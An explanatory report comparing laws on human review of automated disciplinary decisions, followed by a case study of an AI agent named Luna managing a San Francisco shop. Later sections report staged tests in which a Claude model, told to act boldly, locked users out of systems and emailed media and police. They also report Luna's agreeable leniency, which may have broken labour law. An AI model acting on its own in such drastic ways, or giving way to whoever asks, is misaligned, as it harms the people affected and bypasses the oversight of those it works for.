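Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even when people don't invoke it. It binds both public agencies and private companies, and it covers decisions made by a simple threshold as well as by a machine-learning model. If the courier who waited at the hospital worked in an EU country, Article 22 would cover the block on his account, because nobody considered his case and he lost his income.

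Article 22 allows such decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. All of this can happen after the penalty, so the apparent ban on decisions made without human review can amount to only a right to complain about them.

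The courier company would probably argue that it has to remove slow couriers to run its service. European regulators read "necessary" narrowly, and automation is not necessary if a manager could telephone the courier instead. Consent would not help the company much either, because someone who needs the work cannot freely refuse. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. That change would greatly weaken the objection that a manager could have telephoned.

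### When the score is the decision

The word "solely" gives companies a reason to have a person approve automated decisions without really reviewing them. The Court of Justice made that tactic less reliable in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the bank, not the agency, had made the decision.

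If SCHUFA was right, only the bank had made a decision, so the applicant could not ask the agency to explain the score, and the bank was unable to. The court prevented this by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

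Suppose the courier company buys its scores from a supplier and its manager confirms 990 of every 1,000 blocks the software proposes. Under the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 may still apply despite her confirmation, because the supplier's score largely determines the result. The court gave no percentage for "strongly", so a company whose manager cancels one block in five could still argue that its process falls outside Article 22. The ruling is also less clear for a company that both calculates the score and acts on it, because the case concerned two organisations. The court's reasoning seems to fit that situation too.

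In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a step-by-step description that she could not follow would be enough. The court suggested that one acceptable method is to tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

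Such an explanation could help the courier. If the company told him that standing still for 20 fewer minutes each week would have kept him above 60, he could reply that he had spent far longer than that waiting for a lift. A company that considers the answer a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The company may not just refuse, as Uber and Ola tried to do in Amsterdam.

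### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced most of it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, an organisation has been able to make serious decisions by software alone on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so having someone click to approve the software's decision without reviewing it is not enough. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

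In Britain, the company could lawfully block the courier automatically, provided it told him how to challenge the block and somebody considered his challenge. The older restriction still applies to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or union membership, and biometric data used to identify someone. A platform that automatically blocks a courier after a failed selfie check therefore faces a stricter test than one that blocks him for a low score.

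Review on request costs much less than reviewing everyone, and it focuses reviewers' time on the people who say something is wrong. It is reasonable for a small penalty that the organisation can fully reverse. It works badly for people who miss the message or can't wait for a review, as the Robodebt letters showed.

### The AI Act's duties at work

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and leaves individual decisions mostly to other laws. It classes AI as high-risk if an employer uses it to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. AI that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits is also high-risk.

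The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. An employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, tell workers and their representatives before using the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

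None of these duties requires a person to decide each case. One trained supervisor could oversee thousands of automatic warnings and still comply, as long as she could intervene. The Act also defines AI as software that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The courier company's threshold of 60 is such a rule, and so was Robodebt's averaging. So the systems that caused some of the best-documented harm would probably fall outside the EU's main AI law.

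The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for workplace systems. The Act's ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical and safety uses, has applied since February 2025.

### The Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes further than the GDPR for these workers and lists human oversight of algorithmic management among its aims. The National Law Review reports that a human being must take any decision to "restrict, suspend or terminate" a worker's account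 or contract. The same applies to any other decision that does equivalent damage. The rule has no exception for contracts or consent, and it also protects the genuinely self-employed.

The directive also requires the platform to give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect, and to name a person with whom the worker can discuss it. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. A platform that finds it has infringed the worker's rights must correct the decision or, where it can't, pay compensation.

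The overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. The platform must also evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions have affected working conditions and equal treatment. Such an evaluation could show that a fifth of all blocked accounts come from one hospital, which individual reviews would probably never show.

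Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch cite the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all workers surveyed, were later cleared. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and can't confirm that no person was involved. Still, it suggests how many penalties a decent check beforehand might prevent.

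Platforms don't have to follow a directive until a member state turns it into national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and all but four countries missed it (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three the day before: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, judging by the countries listed in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

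A courier in Berlin cannot normally sue a private platform under a directive that Germany has not put into law. He can still rely on the GDPR, which needs no national legislation and which the Dutch regulator used to fine Uber €825 million. The Commission can take governments to court if they miss the deadline for putting a directive into law. Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay with a directive on whistleblowers, but the money does not go to the people who went without protection. According to Stawiska, unions also warned that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws.

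### The ILO convention and Seattle's ordinance

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work. The negotiated text would have governments require platforms to tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them. Workers would also get a written explanation and a human review of automated decisions that close an account or withhold pay. Because the review may come after the decision, the protection is weaker than the EU directive's. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it and normally takes effect a year after the second ratification, so this one can't be in force before June 2027.

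Seattle's ordinance on deactivation, in effect since January 2025, covers delivery and other app-based workers at companies that have at least 250 of them worldwide; separate rules cover ride-hailing drivers. Before deactivating a worker, a company must investigate fairly and give 14 days' notice, with its reasons and the records behind them. It may deactivate someone immediately only for egregious misconduct. The worker can challenge the decision, and a person at the company has to answer. Australia's code for platform workers likewise requires a warning and a chance to respond.

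The ordinance also bars companies from deactivating people for turning down offers, or solely because of their average customer ratings. In Seattle, the Australian rider who lost his account when his rating fell below 85% could have challenged the rule itself, without having to show that the reviewer had been careless.

For the courier at the hospital, the 14 days' notice may help more than anything else in the ordinance. He would learn of the block while still earning, and could send the company a note from the hospital before losing a day's work. The drawback is that a courier who really does dawdle, or who steals small amounts that no one calls egregious, keeps working for another two weeks.

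### California's SB 947

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947 and three other laws on technology at work on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. It applies to public and private employers of any size, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

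The law attaches different duties to different degrees of reliance on software:

| How far the employer relies on the system | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Solely | The employer may not discipline or dismiss on this basis |
| Primarily | A person must corroborate the decision, and the employee must receive a notice |
| To a lesser degree | No corroboration and no notice |

SB 947 does not define "primarily". An employer who wants to avoid the paperwork will describe the software as one factor among several, and that will often be hard to disprove. So in a case about these duties, once someone has shown that an automated system was used, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This puts the burden on the organisation that holds the records, whereas Robodebt put it on the person accused.

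When an employer relies primarily on a system, the reviewer must corroborate its output. Summaries of the law differ on what this requires. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says a manager "will need to" look at evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) says the reviewer must use information from outside the system.

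The enacted text is more lenient. The reviewer may use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output" *or* other relevant information, with evaluations and interviews listed only as examples of the latter. The "or" strongly suggests that the reviewer may rely on the system's data alone, and legislators removed the independent investigation that earlier drafts required. A lawyer could still argue that to corroborate something normally means to confirm it from another source.

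At an Amazon warehouse, a reviewer could therefore open the scanner log, check that the idle gaps add up to 36 minutes, and approve the warning. She would catch a mistake in the addition, but she would not learn that the worker had spent half the time looking for a supervisor unless she chose to ask. If she concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use it. However, the law does not require her to look beyond the log for such problems.

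SB 947 leaves in place California's privacy regulations, which set a higher standard for larger businesses. Under those regulations, a person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. An employer whose reviewers only reread the scanner log might satisfy SB 947 and still have to treat the decision as automated under the privacy regulations, which impose separate duties of notice and access.

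Under SB 947, the employee learns how a decision was made only when the employer announces it. The employer must then send a separate notice in plain language, stating that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. The notice must also give a human contact and mention the ban on retaliation. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data, but has no right to be heard before the decision or to appeal it.

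Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. If a proper review takes 20 minutes of a manager's time and costs the employer $20, an employer that skipped every review would save money, counting penalties alone, if the state punished fewer than one violation in 25. Other remedies make skipping reviews riskier, because the Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief during an investigation, and public prosecutors can go to court for injunctions and damages. Employees cannot sue under the law themselves, so enforcement depends heavily on how many cases the state takes up. The state's labour department had not worked out its own enforcement costs by June, but the Senate Appropriations Committee thought, based on the department's figures for similar laws, that the bill would probably cost it at least millions of dollars a year, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's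 *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026).

That committee's analysis also describes a Californian software developer whose employer's system dismissed him because of an error in its data. The system locked him out of the office and his workstation with no human involvement, and he missed three weeks' pay before the company put things right. SB 947 might not have helped him, because it covers processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and expressly excludes databases, calculators and tools that manage access to buildings and computers. If the employer's software simply cancelled a pass when a record lapsed, it may not count as an automated decision system. Software that only adds up Target's attendance points may also fall outside the bill, since it does little more than a calculator.

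### From SB 7 to SB 947

SB 947 is California's second attempt. Newsom vetoed McNerney's earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) reproduces his veto message. He agreed that employers could harm workers with these systems, but objected to notice requirements that covered "even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed a ban on using customer ratings as the main input, because ratings can help an employer reward good work.

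The new bill left out advance notice to workers and notice to job applicants. It still began with much of SB 7's reach, and lost more of it between June and September:

| | Draft of 4 June 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Penalties covered | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
| Review | Independent investigation | Corroboration, which may use the system's own data |
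| Access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Description |
| Customer ratings | Not the only or main input | No such limit |
| Lawsuits by workers | Allowed | Not provided for |

The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators first removed the right to sue, then removed deactivation and the word "worker" in later amendments. Uber and Lyft were among the bill's registered opponents, though this does not establish why legislators removed the provisions. The rule on burden of proof still mentions a "deactivation decision", but the duties no longer do. California treats most ride-hailing and delivery drivers as independent contractors, so the people most likely to lose work because an automated system blocks them get little protection from the state's law against automated dismissal.

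### How the rules compare

| Rule | What triggers it | When a person must act | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects | Before the penalty; under the contract and consent exceptions, afterwards on request | Data protection authorities, and the affected person in court |
| UK Act of 2025 | A serious decision with no meaningful human involvement | Afterwards on request, with stricter limits for sensitive data | The information regulator, and the affected person in court |
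| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, such as systems that evaluate workers | At no fixed point, but someone must be able to step in | National market authorities |
| Platform Work Directive | Automated monitoring of, or decisions about, platform workers | Before a restriction, suspension or closure, and again on request | Data protection and labour authorities, and workers in court |
| ILO convention, as negotiated | Automated decisions about platform workers | Afterwards | Authorities in countries that ratify it |
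| Seattle ordinance | Deactivation, automated or not | Before, with 14 days' notice, and again after a challenge | The city's labour office, and workers in court |
| California SB 947 | Sole or primary reliance on software to discipline or dismiss | Before | The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

Seattle's rule has the advantage of applying to every deactivation, so the worker doesn't have to prove how much of the decision came from software. Under the GDPR and SB 947, the two sides often fight about that first, and the employer holds nearly all the evidence.

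### Employers' objections and the unions' replies

California's employers opposed both bills. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 947 would regulate low-risk tools, raise costs for employers and consumers, and expose "even the smallest of employers" to costly lawsuits over any misstep. It also said the bill would discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias. The chamber had earlier objected to SB 7's compliance burden in its *Request for Veto* (CalChamber, 2025), and when Newsom vetoed that bill, it called for a "thoughtful, targeted approach" instead (CalChamber, 2025).

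The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, answered that employers had already handed over these decisions. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said California could not have workplaces "where humans are fired by AI". The federation cited a 2025 survey by the careers website ResumeBuilder in which 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, including raises and dismissals. Of those, 20% (12% of everyone surveyed) let AI make final decisions with no human input. The federation also pointed to speed quotas in Amazon's warehouses that led people to skip bathroom breaks.

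The 12% figure comes from a commercial website's poll, which is weak evidence, and the question covered raises as well as dismissals. European research suggests that fully automated discipline is uncommon among employers as a whole. If so, both sides have overstated their case, because a law against a rare practice protects few people and costs most employers little. A company whose managers already review each dismissal only has to add a notice and keep a record.

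The employers' fear of lawsuits made more sense in early June, when the draft let workers sue. Their point about bias deserves more attention than it got. In the experiment with human resources and banking professionals, a fair AI system reduced gender bias, but the reviewers reintroduced their own prejudices. Having a person corroborate a decision will sometimes make it worse. But SB 947 lets employers keep using the fair system, and a reviewer who must find support for a dismissal has less room for prejudice than one who can dismiss on instinct.

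State senator Choi (2025) raised a different objection in *Veto Request*, that unions could waive SB 7's rules in their own contracts while other employers had to comply. SB 947 keeps a waiver of this kind. The union contract must explicitly waive the law's protection, set out pay and working conditions, and provide its own protection from algorithmic management. This seems defensible, since a union can bargain for something better suited to a particular warehouse, though how well workers are protected will depend on how good their union is.

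### Rankings and rewards that the rules miss

Suppose the courier company never blocks anyone and penalises couriers only through their weekly rank, which decides their bonus and choice of shifts. No rule in the table clearly requires a person to review a courier's case before he drops in the ranking and loses the bonus.

Under the GDPR and the UK Act, he would have to show that the ranking affects him about as seriously as a legal decision would. A single bad week probably wouldn't meet that standard, but months of lower pay might, since the Amsterdam appeal court judged Uber's pricing decisions by their combined effect. The AI Act covers software that evaluates workers or allocates tasks according to their behaviour, but a human-written formula that ranks workers by minutes spent standing still probably doesn't count as AI under the Act.

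The Platform Work Directive does better because it covers automated systems of any kind and requires that workers be told how these systems judge their performance. Workers can also ask for an explanation of decisions about pay, assignments and suspensions. But a person has to make the decision only if it restricts a worker's account or does comparable damage, and nobody yet knows how far a worker's orders must fall before a court considers the damage comparable. The ILO text has the same weakness because it reserves human review for the most serious decisions. Seattle's ordinance bars a company from deactivating workers for declining offers, but this protects them little if the company can respond by sending worse offers.

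Older law sometimes fills the gap. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 case in Bologna about the system Deliveroo used to give riders access to shifts. Riders who missed work lost access, even if they had been ill or on strike. The court found this penalty unlawful, although Deliveroo had not closed anyone's account. The ruling depended on which riders the ranking hurt, so the same argument would not help a man penalised only because a lift was broken.

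SB 947 leaves out the most because it applies to a "disciplinary or termination decision" without defining discipline. An employer can therefore say that a smaller bonus or a worse shift is not discipline. The Assembly's privacy committee describes delivery vans with AI cameras that marked drivers down when other cars cut in front of them. The drivers lost their bonuses as a result. Under SB 947, they might have no right to a review or even a notice. California's privacy regulations cover more, including automated decisions about pay and work assignments. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who called the new laws a breakthrough and said there was "much more to be done".

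Most of these rules also don't restrict where an employer sets the threshold for punishment. If the courier company warned the slowest 5% every quarter, its managers could examine each of the 50 cases, correctly confirm that the courier was in the bottom 5%, and send the warning. Seattle comes closest to preventing this, because a company there must be able to defend a policy as reasonable before deactivating anyone under it. Elsewhere, an employer can usually satisfy the duty of human review by checking that a rule was applied accurately, even if the rule is bad.

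## Do AI agents given a goal discipline people on their own?

An employer that uses a scoring system has to choose a measure and a threshold before the software can penalise anyone, but one that gives an AI agent a goal can leave both choices to the agent. In the best-documented case so far, an agent running a shop in San Francisco wrote rules for its staff but failed to apply them for weeks. It recommended dismissing a worker only after people told it to look up the rules.

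### How an agent differs from a scoring system

The courier company's software applies the same pass mark of 60 every week because the mark is written into the program. If the company replaced the software with an agent told to "keep deliveries prompt", the agent might email slow couriers, rearrange the shifts or write a lateness policy. It could also read a courier's message about broken hospital lifts, which the scoring software has no field for.

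A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, so an agent that works for months has to store its notes elsewhere, including any policy it writes, and search for them. The policy has no effect unless something in the agent's current task leads it to the policy. Something also has to prompt the agent to consider a worker's record.

| | Scoring system | AI agent |
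|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | People set it in advance | The agent may write it, and rewrite it later |
| What keeps the rule in force | It is part of the program | The agent has to find and read the text |
| What starts a decision | New data about a person | A message, a timer or a step the agent chose |
| Evidence | The fields it was built to read | Anything it can open, including emails and camera images |
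| The same case twice | Normally the same result | Possibly a different result |

### Luna and the late worker

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the lab put an agent named Luna in charge, gave it a $100,000 budget, a company payment card and internet access, and told it to set up the shop and run it at a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hours, and hired staff after phone interviews. It ran the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. *On Running a Real Business*, a page written in Luna's voice, says that the agent asks staff to do physical tasks but runs the shop day to day.

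Andon Labs legally employed the workers and guaranteed their pay. When it launched the shop, the lab wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (Fortune, 2026).

Luna failed to schedule staff for the shop's second day, Moneywise reports. According to The Next Web, it then emailed every employee asking someone to come in.

Luna later lost track of its attendance policy too. It had written the policy six days before hiring the worker it eventually recommended dismissing, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report by the technology publication The Decoder. The policy said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and that further lateness could lead to dismissal. The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded only six of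 these late arrivals. The worker had also bought food on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

A simple attendance program would have acted much sooner. The worker was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival must have come by the ninth shift. If those nine shifts fell within 30 days and nobody had excused the lateness, Luna's own policy called for a written warning at that point.

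Instead, the process began when the lab's staff stepped in:

1. They told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to think about whether the worker was "really the right fit", as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports.
2. Luna found the policy and proposed a warning.
3. A member of staff pointed out that the worker had already had formal discussions, including a written warning.
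4. Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
5. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and accepted it.
6. A person told the worker, because Luna had advised that it would be best to do this in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

Andon Labs announced the dismissal on 14 August 2026, saying it was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee, though "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". TIME reported the case the same day under the headline *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). Luna had less independence than the headline suggests, since people raised the matter, supplied a decisive fact and carried out the dismissal.

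### How much the staff influenced the result

Luna's first proposal may have been lenient, or it may have applied the policy correctly. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* says Luna proposed a formal warning, which the policy prescribed for someone who had not yet had one. Once staff told Luna about earlier warnings, the policy allowed dismissal. TechFeed, however, says Luna first proposed only a verbal warning, which would have been milder than the policy required.

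LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) says the manager made it clear that dismissal was the desired outcome. Andon Labs' published wording is less explicit, but an employer who asks whether someone is "really the right fit" is hinting at an answer. The staff were steering Luna before it made a recommendation, which differs from reviewing a penalty afterwards, and here their involvement pushed towards the harsher result.

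Accounts also conflict over what warnings the worker had received before then. The Next Web and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* say that Luna had given escalating warnings and arranged extra training over several months. TechFeed reports that an earlier Andon Labs study found 27 unexcused late arrivals among the staff of Luna and Mona, an agent that ran a café in Stockholm, and no warnings for any of them. The warnings may have come after the period the study covered, or from people at the lab.

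The difference matters for judging whether the dismissal was fair. According to LobsterBlog, Luna replied "no worries" when people were late. A worker who hears that repeatedly has good reason to think the attendance policy no longer applies, and a warning after the third late arrival would have given them a chance to improve. In this respect, a rule that nobody enforces for weeks can be harder on a worker than one that software applies from the start.

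The worker was probably not misjudged, however. A colleague told Pirate Wires that the person had been unreliable and strange to work with. The same colleague said the job was the easiest he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". But Ynet reports that other employees found working under an AI manager "nauseating" and "disgusting".

Luna's eventual recommendation was also stricter than some fixed rules would have been. Under Target's points system, 17 late arrivals of more than eight minutes each would total 4.25 points, enough for a meeting with a supervisor but well short of the 12 that lead to dismissal. The cases are not equivalent, because Luna's recommendation was also based on other misconduct. Still, an agent that rarely enforces a rule can impose a severe penalty when it does.

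Andon Labs reviewed the dismissal voluntarily. From July 2027, California's SB 947 will require a person to corroborate a dismissal if the employer relied primarily on a system such as Luna.

### Which model made the recommendation

Luna most likely ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The Star, which quotes Andon Labs' announcement, and TechFeed both name that model, but The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lab may have used Sonnet earlier in the experiment, though the reports do not confirm this.

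The model behind Luna has since changed. A photograph published on 2 December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows a screen in the shop giving Luna's origin as Claude Fable 5.2. For the staff, Luna's name and telephone are the same as before. But an operator that switches models may change how strictly its workers are judged without realising it, much as if it had moved a threshold.

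### The same case with seven models

Andon Labs tested this possibility by replaying the case three times with each of seven AI models. TechFeed reports that four of the models recommended dismissal every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The lab did not explain Terra's results. More capable models generally chose dismissal more consistently.

A user of the social network X then predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that critics had called too eager to please its users, would not fire the worker. When the lab tested the model, it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

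Three runs are too few to measure a model's strictness precisely. A model that recommended dismissal 80% of the time would do so in all three runs about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The difference between Terra and the four strictest models is therefore more informative than small differences among the others. The test also covered only one worker, who had a very bad record, so it can't show how the models would treat someone who had been late four times because of a closed bus route.

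A replay mainly tests how a model judges a case that somebody has given it. Luna's main failure was that it never raised the case. A model could recommend dismissal in every replay and still overlook 17 late arrivals in a real shop.

The models were all lenient when the lab tested them on hiring the worker's replacement. One applicant's record raised several concerns, but all 21 runs recommended hiring. The models treated the applicant's frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. After the lab reminded them of the dismissed worker's behaviour, 18 of the 21 runs recommended checking references first. In the real shop, Luna could not reach any of the applicant's referees, but gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. Seventeen of 21 replays did the same. The lab then required at least one successful reference check, and the applicant did not get the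 job.

The models that always recommended dismissal were therefore stricter with staff only when people pointed out a rule or a past problem. Otherwise, they tended to agree to what the person they were talking to wanted.

### Why a profit goal did not make Luna strict

Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for time off that they received. According to LobsterBlog, seven came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed. Luna did have a reason to be strict, because its only stated objective was profit and a shop that opens 68 minutes late loses sales.

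Luna even let one employee work seven days a week, which may have broken Californian labour law. According to LobsterBlog, the employee wanted to save for a car, and Luna later explained, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. But the case shows that an agent can harm a worker by agreeing to a request as well as by imposing a penalty.

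By August the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to about $61,200. Ynet reports that Lukas Petersson, the lab's co-founder, blamed this partly on Luna's lenient management. The drop also includes the cost of stocking and running a new shop, so it does not show how much the lateness cost.

Lost memory explains why Luna did not apply the attendance policy, but not why it approved every request for leave. LobsterBlog attributes the leniency to training that rewards models for being helpful. This is plausible, because such training could lead a model to favour a person making a request over the shop's profits. It also fits an earlier example in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). A customer persuaded a shopkeeping agent to include scores for trust and business in every message. The agent then appeared to pay far more attention to these proxy measures than to profit, and offered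 the customer credit on poor terms.

Models also differ in how often they side with employees. LobsterBlog cites Andon Labs' figures for staged conflicts between employees and their employer, in which GLM 5.2 sided with the employees 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. If those figures are right, an employer could make its management stricter by switching models.

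### Agents told to act boldly

Anthropic described a very different reaction in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025. In staged tests, the company gave the model tools such as a command line, showed it users who appeared to be doing something seriously wrong, and instructed it to take initiative or act boldly. The model sometimes locked the users out of computer systems or emailed the media and law enforcement to report them.

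In a real workplace, locking someone out in this way would be a disciplinary decision made without human review. Anthropic warned that such interventions could go wrong if the agent had incomplete or misleading information. For example, an accountant preparing a fraud-awareness exercise might have a folder of invented fraudulent invoices. An agent that found the folder but not the reason for it could wrongly lock the accountant out.

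Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this behaviour independently in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, using staged cases of misconduct and models from several developers. How often agents reported the misconduct to outsiders varied widely between model families. Agents reported it substantially more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when they had a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed workflow to follow.

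The Opus 4 tests gave the model strong evidence, an instruction to act and the means to do so, all within a short session. Luna had to notice a pattern across 23 shifts while also ordering stock and answering the phone, and the rule it needed was in a file it was not reading. These differences partly explain why Opus 4 intervened too readily and Luna hardly at all. The staged tests show what a model can do under particular instructions, but not how often agents lock people out in ordinary use. Luna was working under ordinary conditions, but there was only one dismissal at the shop.

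### Would better memory lead to continuous enforcement?

Luna stopped applying a reasonable rule, unlike scoring systems such as Robodebt, which penalised too many people partly because they never stopped applying a bad one. An agent would be much more like a scoring system if it kept track of its rules, recorded every breach and checked the records without a reminder.

An employer could get much of this with current models. It could put the attendance policy in the agent's standing instructions, connect the agent to a clock-in system, and set a timer that prompts it each evening to compare the day's arrivals with the policy. The timer would do what Andon Labs' staff did, but every day and for every worker.

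Repeated checks could also make dismissal likely even if a model usually doesn't recommend it. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of recommending dismissal each time it reviews a particular worker's record, as GPT-4o did in the replays, and the employer acts on the first such recommendation. If each check were independent, the chance of dismissal would be 67% after five weekly checks and 89% after ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰), even if the worker did nothing further wrong. An agent that remembered its earlier decisions and the reasons for them might avoid this by treating the matter as closed. Better memory could therefore protect workers from repeated checks, though it could also expose them to stricter enforcement.

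Newer models have improved at some parts of the job. In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic ran Project Vend, in which an agent kept a small shop in Anthropic's office. The first agent lost money, and Anthropic says staff talked it into selling metal cubes at a substantial loss. The Next Web reports that a second phase with a newer model and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks, but the agent remained naive about contracts and impostors. Agents might likewise become more reliable at enforcing rules before they get better at judging when to make an exception.

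Petersson says a human manager would have fired the worker much sooner, and that the experiment did not show that an AI would be a more ruthless boss than a person. He is less confident about later models. He told reporters that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them.

Older scoring systems with permanent records apply rules that people gave them. Luna's staff handbook suggests that an agent with a reliable memory would also apply rules it had written itself. If Luna added one rule a week, its staff would have 52 new rules to follow after a year, and the employer might not have read any of them.

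## How can a system be made to stop and wait for a person?

Luna's recommendation to dismiss the shop worker took effect only after people at Andon Labs had accepted it. The courier company could build in a similar pause. Its software would send the courier a warning on Monday that his account was due to close on Friday, and would keep the account open until a manager had heard from him. He could explain about the lifts while he was still earning. But a courier who dawdles would also get four more days, and the same delay for a drunk driver could kill someone. The company therefore has to decide which penalties should wait for a manager and make sure the software holds them until then.

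### Hearings before a penalty

In 1968, New York City could stop a person's welfare payments after a caseworker had discussed any doubts with them, a supervisor had agreed, and the city had sent a letter giving seven days' notice. The recipient could send a written statement to a more senior official, but could not speak to that official or question witnesses. Recipients could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. One of the people who sued, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs.

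The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) held that due process required a hearing first. Welfare pays for food and housing, so stopping it during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone in that position is also less able to fight a bureaucracy. The hearing could be much simpler than a trial, but it had to include:

- notice of the reasons, in good time
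- a chance to speak to the person deciding and to question witnesses
- a lawyer, if the recipient brought one
- an impartial decision-maker who had taken no part in the original decision and who gave reasons based on the evidence.

An agency could avoid this extra hearing by continuing payments until the full hearing. The court also accepted that officials may sometimes act before a hearing to protect the public, for example by seizing food that is unfit to eat.

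Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) allowed an agency to end disability benefits without a prior hearing. Eldridge had received them for anxiety and back trouble. The agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him why it thought he had recovered, and let him reply in writing. The court weighed three factors:

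- the person's interest, including how long a wrongful loss might last
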